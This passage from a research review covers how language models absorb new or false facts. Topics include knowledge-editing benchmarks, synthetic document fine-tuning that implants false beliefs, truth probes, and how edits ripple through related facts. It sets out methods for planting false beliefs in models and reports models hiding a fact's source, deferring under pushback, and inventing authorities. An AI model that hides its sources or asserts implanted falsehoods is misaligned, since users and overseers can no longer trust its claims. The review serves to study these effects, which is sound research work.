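GRACE, another method with an added memory, gained 46 points on the original question but only 0.5 points when the question was reworded, which suggests that it mostly matches the original wording.

The 19-point gain on swapped treatments may overstate how well models handle direction. In 43% of the benchmark's facts, the two treatments do equally well, so swapping them leaves the answer unchanged. A model that just repeated the old label would get all of these right. Scoring the facts whose answer reverses separately would show how much of the gain comes from using the relation.

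The last two tasks probably aren't just too hard for small models. Putting the evidence in the prompt raised scores by 20 to 50 points on every kind of task, so the models could use the facts when the prompt supplied them. The recommendation results are still difficult to interpret, because one trial showing that FULV does worse than IFL shouldn't change a doctor's advice if a third treatment beats both. GPT-4o graded the open answers, and its grades agreed less closely with those of two clinicians on the recommendations than on the comparisons.

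Thede and colleagues also asked the models about other conditions within the same group of cancers, to see whether adding a new fact changed answers about related ones. Scores on these questions fell slightly after fine-tuning and much more after MEMIT or AlphaEdit, two methods that rewrite selected weights. Fine-tuned models also lost much of what they had gained from earlier batches, often 20 to 30 points, as they were trained on later ones.

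The pattern also appears outside medicine. On changing facts from Wikidata, one of the fine-tuning methods gained 41.9 points on the original questions and 20.2 on paraphrases, but lost 1.9 on multi-step questions. MedKIT mainly varies the method of updating the model. Zhang's results suggest varying the training text as well, since indirect texts improved the kind of multi-step answers that failed here.

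### A test plan for one invented fact

Suppose we fine-tune a model on the sentence "Orla Venstrup is the Inspector of Kites for Iceland" and want to know what it has learned. The person and the office are invented, so the model saw nothing in pre-training that supports or contradicts the fact. Each country has only one such inspector, so the reverse statement, "The Inspector of Kites for Iceland is Orla Venstrup," is also true. Iceland is real, so the model can combine the new fact with something it already knows.

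We fine-tune on ten wordings, always with the name first, and hold back the following questions:

| Test | Question | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Which country's kites does Orla Venstrup inspect? | Iceland |
| Reversal | Who is the Inspector of Kites for Iceland? | Orla Venstrup |
| Two-step | What is the capital of the country whose kites Orla Venstrup inspects? | Reykjavik |
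| Decoy | Which country's kites does Marek Dunholt inspect? | "I don't know", or at least no preference for Iceland |
| Control | What is Iceland's currency? | The króna, as before |

Marek Dunholt does not appear in the training data. The control must be a question the model answered correctly before training, so that a wrong answer afterward counts as a loss. We also check that the model can name Iceland's capital, and that it passes the first three tests when the sentence about Orla is in the prompt. If it fails them there, the questions are too hard for the later results to mean much.

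| Paraphrase | Reversal | Two-step | Decoy | Control | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | The model memorised the sentences, or can't retrieve the fact from these questions |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | It links the name to the country but can't build on the link |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass | It can use the fact, but only from the name: the reversal curse |
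| Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | It can answer in both directions, but can't combine the fact with old knowledge |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | It may answer "Iceland" to any question about kites |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | It learned a usable fact and damaged an old one |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | It probably learned a usable fact without obvious damage |

A model that fails a paraphrased question may still recognise the fact. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to recognise a new fact before they can produce it, and that the training error doesn't reveal this stage. We should therefore also ask the model whether Orla inspects kites for Iceland and, separately, whether she does so for Norway. If it says yes to both, it has learned to agree, and its answers don't show that it recognises the fact.

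If the model fails the decoy question, its correct answers to the paraphrase and two-step questions may not depend on Orla being named. As with Alice and Athens, we can check by training a second copy of the model with Norway in place of Iceland, along with facts that assign other inspectors to other countries. The second copy's two-step answer should change to Oslo for Orla and stay the same for everyone else.

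A model's probabilities can show a partial reversal even when its top answer does not. The best comparison keeps the name fixed and changes the country. If "Orla Venstrup" has a probability of 0.2% after both the question about Iceland and the same question about Bolivia, training has made the name more likely in general without linking it to Iceland. If the probability is 2% for Iceland and 0.2% for Bolivia, there is a weak reverse link, even though the model would usually name someone else. Comparing Orla with a different name would be less reliable, because models favour names they have been trained to produce.

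One fact is too few for a firm conclusion, because a single answer may be luck. With 50 invented inspectors assigned to countries at random, we can compare the rate of correct answers on each test before and after training. With Mehri and Schütze's arbitrary labels, we could also test whether a new fact carries over to other subjects. If the sentence contradicted an answer the model already gave, as an implanted false fact does, we would also have to check whether the old answer returns when the question changes.

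## False facts taught through many documents

A model fine-tuned on a false claim about baking cakes may return to its old answer when the question is phrased differently, because the claim conflicts with what it learned in pre-training. The claim that Orla Venstrup inspects kites for Iceland has no such conflict. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, describe a method for replacing old answers more thoroughly. In one example, they taught a model that cakes should bake at 450°F with frozen butter in the batter, instead of the usual 350°F with butter at room temperature.

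Synthetic document fine-tuning works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true, and draw a list of key facts from it.
2. For each key fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks or news articles, and comes up with ideas for each kind.
3. The language model writes the documents, then revises them to make them more consistent with the description.
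4. The researchers fine-tune another model on about 40,000 of these documents, as if they were ordinary pre-training text.

Researchers want to use the method in safety research, for example to give a model a false belief about its situation and see how it behaves, or to replace dangerous knowledge with harmless errors. Neither would work if the model only recited the claim. The method is also useful for studying belief itself, because researchers know both the old answer and the new one and can check which the model relies on.

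Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim in many contexts. They leave open whether language models really have beliefs. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, and the model behaved consistently with this false law in only some contexts. It used the cubic law to solve a physics problem, but it chose the correct law when it saw both described and had to reason about which was true.

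### Twenty-four false claims and three ways to teach them

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, turned this loose idea of belief into three criteria:

- **Generality:** the model uses the claim in tasks that involve it only indirectly.
- **Robustness:** the model keeps to the claim when someone challenges it or asks it to examine its own views.
- **Internal resemblance:** the model represents the claim in much the same way as things it learned in pre-training.

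They tested 24 false claims, which they sorted by how strongly the model's existing knowledge contradicts them:

| Class | Example | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the real event |
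| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge, on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers taught Llama 3.3 70B one claim at a time, using three methods. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) for each claim, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For direct weight editing, they broke each description into short statements and used AlphaEdit to change the answers, for instance from 350°F to 450°F. For document fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

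This comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it changes single associations, while these claims are stories with many connected parts. But giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement didn't help.

### From cakes to bakery budgets

The researchers tested generality with three kinds of task. For the cake claim, a model might have to write code for a smart oven, describe temperature-related safety rules for a commercial kitchen, or make a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation built from a chain of assumptions) of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Oven temperature matters to the estimate because it affects how long ovens last.

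Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false account or the true one. Prompting and document fine-tuning both led models to use the false claims in all three kinds of task, though less reliably for egregious claims. Editing mostly failed to do this. The false cubic law of gravity, for example, affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

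The scores leave out ambiguous responses, so they may overstate how often a model commits to a false claim. Scores for events after the training data ends also need to be compared with the original model's, because that model already favoured many of the false versions. The researchers chose surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that the event hadn't happened.

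Document variety mattered more for indirect tasks than for direct questions. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the description answered direct questions about as well as the others but used the claim much less in indirect tasks. Zhang, Li and Wu found a similar difference between plain and indirect texts about invented capitals.

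Other researchers have had more trouble getting models to use what they learned. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, report that their models could recall an implanted fact when asked directly but often didn't use it in later tasks. They got better results by leaving out the ordinary web pages and by writing documents that resembled the test tasks. The second change makes the test less demanding, because a model trained on documents that describe a rule in the context of a particular programming task doesn't have to generalize much to apply it in a similar one.

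Slocum and colleagues had added the web pages because models trained without them brought up the implanted claim where it didn't belong. For example, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval might mention the drug when asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. This unjustified spread is much like "vermilion" turning up in answers about sand. Adding web pages reduced it, as did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model wasn't trained to produce, but the models still mentioned the claims somewhat more often than the original model did.

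### Asking the model to doubt itself

A prompted model can use a claim in its work but abandon it when challenged, so the researchers also challenged the models in three ways. In the first test, they told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns, pointing out contradictions.

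Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but models trained on documents usually kept it unless it was egregious. The trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made little difference. The researchers taught six false claims to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false and true accounts in at most 10% of cases. In one response, it acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F.

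Consistent behaviour could still be role-play. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?*, a forum post that partly replicates the work of Wang and colleagues, used a system prompt to tell Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils easily. The model scored 100% on all four of their main belief tests, so these tests can't distinguish belief from pretence.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that false facts were true. It did well on ordinary questions but poorly when they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning. In the forum post, however, a model told to pretend still scored close to 100% under similar pressure. The post's test covered only two claims, and the wording of the instruction may matter.

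Training experiments provide better evidence against role-play. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned a model on conversations whose system prompt described the claim as false and told the model to pretend it was true. Once they removed that prompt, the model no longer acted as if the claim were true. By contrast, models that learn a claim from ordinary synthetic documents still treat it as true in normal conversation.

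A simple warning had much less effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that somebody had inserted the document to make models believe something false. This reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the original model could easily identify the documents as false when asked. Changing how credible the people and institutions in the documents seemed also made little difference. Hase and colleagues observed that a person would ask who was making a strange claim. Models trained this way seem to take little account of the source, even when the text gives good reason for doubt.

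### What a truth probe can pick up

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal representations. They trained the standard probe on 200 general-knowledge questions, then tested it on pairs of statements, one false and one true, such as that the right oven temperature is 450°F and that it is 350°F. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

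Both prompting and document fine-tuning usually produced this reversal, though not for the most egregious claims. But the prompted models' answers changed back under pressure, so passing the standard probe doesn't show that a belief is stable.

In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any single direction in the model's representations separates the implanted falsehoods from the truth. They taught 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and included 20 topics they had not trained it on. They then trained a probe on statements about 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic.

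The experiment includes true implanted facts because a probe could otherwise succeed by recognising material from synthetic documents, whether or not the model represented it as false. Topics without implanted facts show whether the probe also works on ordinary knowledge. Testing the probe on a topic it wasn't trained on prevents it from succeeding by memorising which statements about cakes, for example, are false.

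The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on all the events from after the end of the model's training data and on three of the five from before it. When the researchers removed the true implanted facts from the probe's training, it became better at detecting the false events from before the cutoff. Some of the apparent evidence that the model disbelieved the falsehoods had therefore come from the way it learned the facts.

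Even with these controls, Slocum and colleagues caution that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". They found that one of the stricter probes relied on features linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. A model might accept the cake claim but represent it differently because so many documents called it unexpected.

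When a false claim concerns an event after the training data ends, the model has no knowledge that contradicts it. If a probe fails to detect that such a claim is false, this shows only that the model can absorb a new fact, which is easier than overturning an old one. The three claims about earlier events are better evidence, but three is a small number.

Plausibility also predicts the behavioural results. Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the false options in multiple-choice questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability explained around 60% of the variation on most of the belief tests. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive. For the more plausible claims, 2,000 to 10,000 documents were usually enough, while adding more continued to help with egregious claims.

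Further training can reveal weaknesses in an implanted belief that questions and probes miss. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to implant a belief that conflicted with an association the model already had. The model passed behavioural tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, but what it learned in another round of training still followed the old association. Documents that introduced a new association did steer later learning. These experiments used one model and one training task, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

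### Do neighbouring beliefs move?

A model that really believes astronomers discovered a dwarf planet in 2024 should also treat it as more likely that schools have updated their science lessons. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, another forum post, tested related beliefs like this one in Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. It used three of the egregious claims from Wang and colleagues: the cake advice, the dwarf planet, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location.

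The measurements come from a probe rather than from the models' answers. It takes the vector *a* that represents a statement in a middle layer and turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

credence = σ(w · a)

w = average *a* for true statements − average *a* for false statements

Here σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The statements used to find *w* were simple claims about what Spanish words mean. For each false claim, the author tested 20 statements that the claim made more likely, the negations of those statements, and 20 unrelated statements as a control.

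| Claim | Model | Claim itself | Supported statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cakes | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
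| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

With the smaller model, scores for the supported statements rose in all three experiments. Scores for the control statements also changed, so some of the rise may be due to a general disturbance. Control scores were steadier in the larger model, where scores for the supported statements rose only for the mathematics claim.

The probe's numbers aren't quite credences, because those for a statement and its negation don't always add up to 1. For the dwarf planet, they added up to 1.20 in the smaller model before any training. In the same untrained model, the probe's number for the claim that mathematics varies with location was apparently 68%. Changes in the numbers are more informative than their levels, but a probe that starts from such odd values may be responding to something other than truth.

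Extreme starting credences also didn't protect beliefs from change. Credence rose most in supported statements that started low and fell most in negations that started high. The rank correlation between starting credence and change averaged −0.67 for the supported statements and −0.39 for the negations. The control statements showed no such trend, so random measurement error is an unlikely explanation.

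The pattern could still arise because statements that start with a higher credence have less room to rise. If training closes 30% of the gap between each supported statement's credence and 1, a statement at 0.1 rises by 0.27 and one at 0.9 by only 0.03, even though training affects both in the same way. The controls can't rule this out, because nothing pushes their credence up or down.

This also explains how the result can be consistent with the finding that implausible claims are harder to implant. In the larger model, credence in the cake claim rose by 0.38 but still fell short of acceptance at 0.47, while credence in the dwarf planet claim rose by only 0.09 and ended at 0.94.

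### When true and false become harder to separate

The post's most worrying result concerns statements unrelated to the implanted claims, such as the true statement that the Great Wall is in China and the false one that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. The author measured separation, which is the average credence in true statements minus the average credence in false ones.

| Fine-tuning data | Separation, 3B | Separation, 8B |
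|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Cakes | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Mathematics claim | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Travel-booking dialogues | not tested | 0.88 |
| Conversations with an assistant | not tested | 0.89 |
| Correct mathematics problems | not tested | 0.75 |

Separation fell after training on each false claim, even when the author fitted a new probe to the changed model. The author concludes that exposure to false facts caused the fall. But training on correct mathematics problems lowered separation by 0.13, nearly as much as the average fall of 0.15 for the false claims in the same model, so unfamiliar or narrow text may be enough to lower it.

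The experiment has no control set of synthetic documents about true facts, written in the same way. Such a set would keep the style and narrow focus but remove the falsehood. The test also used just 40 statements, and lower separation between true and false statements doesn't necessarily mean more errors. A model that averages 0.70 on true statements and 0.03 on false ones may still classify almost all of them correctly with a cutoff of 0.5.

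### False facts in the prompt, and what happens under pushback

Fine-tuning a new model for every claim takes a lot of compute. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would believe any fact they gave it. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about roughly a thousand facts, placing each document's fact in a special tag before the text. They then put new false facts in the tag and talked to the model as usual.

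A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without ever citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model met this standard only 9% of the time, because it usually mentioned where the fact came from. In a separate series of training runs, the rate on new facts was 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

Pushback revealed a difference between the models that was not apparent from these questions. The researchers asked the model about a fact, objected that reliable sources contradicted it, and then objected again, citing authoritative references. They made eight attempts with each of 25 facts and counted an attempt only if the model asserted the fact at both the start and the end. The new model kept asserting the facts more often than the original model with the same prompt, but less often than models trained on thousands of documents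 about that single fact.

This did not show in the model's internal representations. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's intermediate states into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the new model, they were about as rare for false facts as for true ones. The prompted models in Slocum's experiments also passed an internal test but then abandoned the false facts under pressure, so a model can meet one criterion and fail another.

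However, a model that gives way to objections doesn't necessarily disbelieve the fact. Being told that authoritative references contradict a claim is a reason to reconsider it, and chatbots often defer to users even when the chatbot is right. Raising the same objections to true facts would help, because if a model abandoned true and false facts equally often, the test would mainly measure its readiness to agree.

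Sutradhar and Roger trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised its score under pushback, but they warn that the model may only have learned to hide where the fact came from.

Their study adds some support for the forum post's concern about truth. They asked models whether 24 real things and invented ones, such as the "Ondari River", were real or fictional. Models trained on a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. That model's training included true facts and ordinary conversations, which may have helped.

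### Misinformed or hallucinating?

A model that recommends baking cakes at 450°F is hallucinating in the broad sense of giving a fluent false answer. Kaplan and colleagues would also count the answer as a hallucination if the model had said 350°F before training. But "misinformed" describes the model better, because it learned the number from 40,000 documents rather than making it up.

Implanted claims are also more consistent than confabulated ones. A model that makes up a birthday gives a different one when asked again, but it mostly repeats an implanted claim even if the question is reworded, the model reasons for longer, or the question is in a language that the training documents didn't use. A method that detects hallucinations by comparing repeated answers would probably miss implanted claims.

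When the model adjusts a bakery's maintenance budget, it is drawing a reasonable conclusion from a false premise, so the change is justified spread even though the result is wrong. Mentioning Relyvrio in advice about a novel is unjustified spread, and would be even if everything the model said about the drug were true.

This assumes the model accepts the claim. A model that recognises the claim as fiction and role-plays believing it is neither misinformed nor hallucinating. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether synthetic documents have implanted a belief is much like checking for any other belief, and that the model may still be role-playing.

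Invented evidence is a clearer case of hallucination, but it can be hard to recognise. In one of Sutradhar and Roger's examples, the model dismissed the true account as outdated and supported the fact in its prompt with an authority that nobody had supplied, which is confabulation. One of Slocum's models, while improving a trading program, cited 2018 research by a Dr Elena Marconi. She doesn't exist either, but the model was recalling her, because she appears in the description on which its training documents were based. A user would find the two citations equally fabricated, and would need the training documents to tell which one the model had invented.

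## A changed fact in a graph of real-world knowledge

A model that learns a false fact about a real country or company may also lose related true facts. To detect this, researchers have to choose which other questions to ask. The first large tests used questions whose answers either followed logically from the change or clearly didn't depend on it.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a test of this kind, RippleEdits, from Wikidata. In one example, the musician Prince gains a sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The edited model should then name Prince as Nicholas's sibling, and should name Nicholas when asked for a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. It should still name Tyka Nelson as Prince's sister, and its answer about his mother shouldn't change. Three methods that edit weights averaged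 between 38% and 66% on such questions, depending on the model, counting only edits that had worked. Stating the change in the prompt scored higher than editing the weights. When an edited model failed, it usually declined to answer or produced a new error, and gave its old answer in at most 32% of cases.

Fine-tuning has the same weakness. Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *ChainEdit*, used LoRA to teach Llama 3 8B facts from RippleEdits. The model learned every fact but correctly answered only 23.7% of the questions about their logical consequences. Accuracy rose to 65.7% when they also trained it on consequences the model had helped work out. They point out that the benchmark can mark sound reasoning as wrong, because a model that places a university in a different city than Wikidata does will draw a different conclusion about its graduates.

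Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for an explanation in the weights. For each fact, they computed the gradient, which lists how much a small change in each weight would raise the probability of the answer. They then compared the gradients of the edited fact x and a linked fact y:

GradSim(x, y) = cosine similarity of ∇P(answer to x) and ∇P(answer to y)

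A GradSim value near 1 means that the same weight changes make both answers more probable. GradSim is therefore a measurable quantity related to K in Ren's formula for a training step. Its correlation with how well linked answers changed to match an edit was up to 0.85.

GradSim does not account for logic. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the statement and its negation were very similar. The models tended to answer "Syria" even when asked which language he speaks. But for facts that an edit should not change, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in probability. They also did not manipulate GradSim, so it may not be what makes an update spread.

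RippleEdits tests only facts within two links of the edited fact. Cohen and colleagues note that it can't show, for example, whether changing France's capital affects a model's answer about the population of Poland.

### One false answer among 432,562 facts

Zhang and colleagues, whose finding about spelling was discussed earlier, looked for this more distant damage. They built a graph called FACTPROP, with 100,015 entities and 432,562 facts of 39 types. They generated the facts with a language model and kept those they could verify against Wikidata. They left out relations with several right answers, such as a person's children, because a changed answer might still be correct. According to the dataset's card, *FACTPROP*, 75,357 of the links are inverses, so the number of distinct facts may be closer to 357,000.

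Each experiment replaced a true answer with a plausible false one, such as Lyon instead of Paris as the capital of France. A LoRA adapter was then trained on 650 questions: 150 asked for the changed fact in different words, 400 concerned neutral facts from distant parts of the graph, and 100 came from outside the graph. The neutral and outside questions were meant to keep the rest of the model's behaviour stable.

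Two facts are one link apart if they share an entity. The researchers sampled up to 30 facts at each distance from one to five links and kept those that the model had answered correctly before training. Afterwards they asked the same questions in exactly the same words:

flip rate = facts now answered wrongly / facts answered correctly before

Kaplan and colleagues measure this kind of hallucination, in which a correct answer becomes wrong. Some of the new answers near the changed fact may be justified, though. If Lyon is the capital of France, "France" is no longer the right answer to "Which country has Paris as its capital?" Such cases should be rare five links from the changed fact.

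Facts flipped at all five distances. The overall flip rate was 37.7% for Qwen3.5-2B, 52.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, 33.6% for Qwen3.6-27B and 21.3% for Gemma-4-31B.

### Why facts about the United States might flip

The main finding concerns an answer's popularity, which the researchers define as the number of facts in the graph that have that answer. The most popular answer is "United States". Apple Inc. is the answer to 467 facts, while the fruit is the answer to four. Popularity correlates moderately with how often Wikipedia articles mention an entity (0.41) and weakly with how many people view its page (0.26).

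In all four models, facts with popular answers flipped more often than facts with rare answers, whether or not the changed fact was itself popular. Earlier work had found that models learn obscure facts less easily and lose them sooner, but the test here used only facts that the model had answered correctly.

Zhang and colleagues also report that changing a popular fact causes more flips elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. A later experiment on the same model doesn't support this. Changing ten popular facts flipped 80.5% of the facts tested, while changing ten rare ones flipped 85.1%. Ten facts per group are too few to show that changing rare facts causes more flips, but the evidence that popular facts are vulnerable is much stronger than the evidence that changing them flips more of the other facts.

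The researchers suggest that popular facts share representations or retrieval pathways with many other facts. In the three models they examined, changing a popular fact altered attention to entities one link away more than changing a rare fact did. For more distant entities, the results were mixed.

Guessing could also make popular answers look vulnerable. A model that says "United States" whenever it doesn't know where a company is based will often be right, and one correct answer was enough for a fact to count as known. A small change to the model could change that guess without any loss of knowledge. Repeating the question, as SliCK does, would remove only some of these cases, because a model can make the same guess every time. Asking about invented companies and counting how often the model says "United States" would be a better check.

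The type of question may matter too. Many questions have a country as the answer, so they probably make up much of the popular group. At least some of the changed facts were also of this type, such as the country a city is in. Errors that spread through shared wording, as in Dang and colleagues' experiments, could therefore produce the same result. Comparing popular and rare answers to the same type of question would help separate the effect of popularity from that of question type, but Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work.

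### Anchoring a hundred facts

If popular facts are the most vulnerable, protecting them might protect other facts too. The researchers' remedy, PopAnchor, adds a penalty, weighted at 0.1, much like the one Kaplan and colleagues used in self-distillation. The penalty applies to a small set of popular questions, called anchors, instead of the training questions. The anchors come from parts of the graph with no path to the facts under test.

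Zhang and colleagues compared different choices of 100 anchors. They also tried the method on two existing collections of false facts, CounterFact and MQuAKE-CF, changing 100 facts at once and testing facts that shared no entity with the changed ones. The table gives flip rates for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Anchors | FACTPROP, one link | FACTPROP, five links | FACTPROP, average | CounterFact | MQuAKE-CF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
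| None | 93.9% | 74.6% | 79.8% | 89.9% | 89.7% |
| Random | 82.0% | 71.9% | 74.7% | 76.4% | 48.3% |
| Rare answers | 92.5% | 65.2% | 71.6% | 86.3% | 69.8% |
| Popular answers | 81.1% | 63.9% | 68.0% | 72.1% | 41.4% |
| Similar questions | not tested | not tested | not tested | 79.6% | 50.7% |

Popular anchors gave the lowest flip rate in every column. On FACTPROP, though, most of the improvement came from having any anchors. Rare anchors lowered the average flip rate by 8.2 points and popular ones by 11.8. Rare anchors also did better than random ones on FACTPROP, which is odd if popularity is what makes an anchor useful, but they did worse than random ones on the other two collections.

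The results may also vary a lot between runs. With Gemma on MQuAKE-CF, the flip rate was 9.3% without anchors, 6.2% with popular ones and 35.1% with random ones. Anchors penalize changes to old answers, so adding them shouldn't nearly quadruple the flip rate. Qwen3.5-9B flipped 79.8% of facts here without anchors, compared with 52.4% in the larger set of runs described above. That difference is more than twice the effect of the popular anchors, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain it.

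### Apple Inc. and Apple Corps

The model may simply confuse entities with similar names. Changing a fact about Apple Inc. might affect its answers about Apple Corps, the Beatles' company, because the names are similar rather than because the graph links them. To test this, Zhang and colleagues compared names using the Levenshtein ratio, which is based on how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. It is 1 for identical names and 0 for names with nothing in common. They analysed about 139,000 pairs, each made up of the entity in the changed fact and an entity in a tested fact.

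| Similarity of names | Share of pairs | Flip rate | Share of all flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% | 26.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% | 61.7% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 or more | 0.8% | 63.5% | 1.4% |

Answers flip much more often when the names are very similar, but such names are so rare that they account for only about one flip in 70. The group with the most similar names may also include identical names, in which case some of its flips would be in other facts about the changed entity itself. According to the dataset card, 5,037 Wikidata entries correspond to more than one node in the graph, so duplicates could also add to this group.

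The researchers then compared only facts at the same distance from the same changed fact. Across 588 such groups, the correlation between name similarity and flipping averaged 0.0002, so similar spelling explains very little of the damage.

This can be consistent with the finding that new facts interfere with old ones when their representations overlap, because names that are spelled alike aren't necessarily represented alike. "Milan" and "Mulan" differ by one letter, but a model has little reason to represent an Italian city and a Chinese heroine similarly. It probably represents Milan and Turin in much the same way, although their names are quite different. A graph of real entities contains many such pairs, and the Levenshtein ratio would not capture their similarity. By contrast, in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with towns like Bergadena, names with similar spellings also had similar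 representations.

The anchors chosen for similarity are inconclusive because Zhang and colleagues selected them by using a separate, small language model to compare whole questions, not the model they were training.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. They applied five editing methods to GPT-J using RippleEdits. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did, and 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same became wrong. More of these became wrong when their keys, the vectors the edited layer uses to look up facts, were closer to the edited fact's key. Damage was also greater where these facts were packed closely together. These are correlations too, but they involve real names and the model's own representations. The same measurement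 on FACTPROP could show whether popular facts flip more often because their keys lie in crowded regions.

The name comparison also doesn't account for the wording of the questions. Two cities with very different names can appear in almost identical questions about which country they are in, so this control doesn't rule out the surface pattern that Dang and colleagues found.

### How many facts would have flipped anyway?

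A flip rate of 80% would make a model almost useless for factual questions. It would be remarkable if one false fact about France caused this by spreading through related knowledge, but general damage from the training would look much the same.

The researchers planned a check for this, with 50 questions unrelated to the changed fact or its surroundings, but they report no scores for it. They also report no run in which every training answer was true. Kaplan and colleagues used such a baseline to show that unknown facts, not fine-tuning in general, caused their model's losses. For FACTPROP, the natural baseline would use the same 650 questions with "Paris" in place of "Lyon". If half of the test facts still flipped, the false answer would be an unlikely cause.

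The neutral questions could themselves do harm. Zhang and colleagues drew them from the graph but didn't say whether the models already knew the answers. If the models didn't, Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that 400 obscure but true facts might do more damage than one false fact.

Several of the results look like general damage. On Qwen3.5-9B, the flip rate without anchors fell only from 93.9% at one link to 74.6% at five. On CounterFact, it was 89.9% for facts that shared no entity with the changed ones, although changing 100 facts at once makes wide damage more likely. Such damage isn't inevitable, since Gemma's flip rate on MQuAKE-CF was 9.3%.

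Earlier results with LoRA support this. Pletenev and colleagues report shares of worsened questions that understate the damage, because most of their test questions were ones the model had never answered correctly and so couldn't get worse on. Of the 6,663 questions that could get worse, about 17% did after Llama learned one new fact, and about 77% did after it learned ten. Learning a few new facts can therefore disturb most of what a model knows, at least on one set of questions, and no chain of related facts is needed to explain it.

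Zhang's adapters changed only the attention layers, but that restriction didn't protect old facts in Kaplan and colleagues' larger models either.

The lost facts may also still be in the weights, hidden by the kind of shared shift Palit and colleagues describe. All 150 questions about the changed fact have the same answer, so a general push towards "Lyon" could remain useful throughout training, although the neutral questions would counteract it. In Palit's small transformer, a higher learning rate also hid more of the old facts. If this explains the flips, many of the wrong answers should be "Lyon" itself or other French cities, and removing the largest direction from each weight update should restore many of the old answers. Zhang and colleagues report how many answers became wrong, but not what the wrong answers were.

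### Damage that fades with distance

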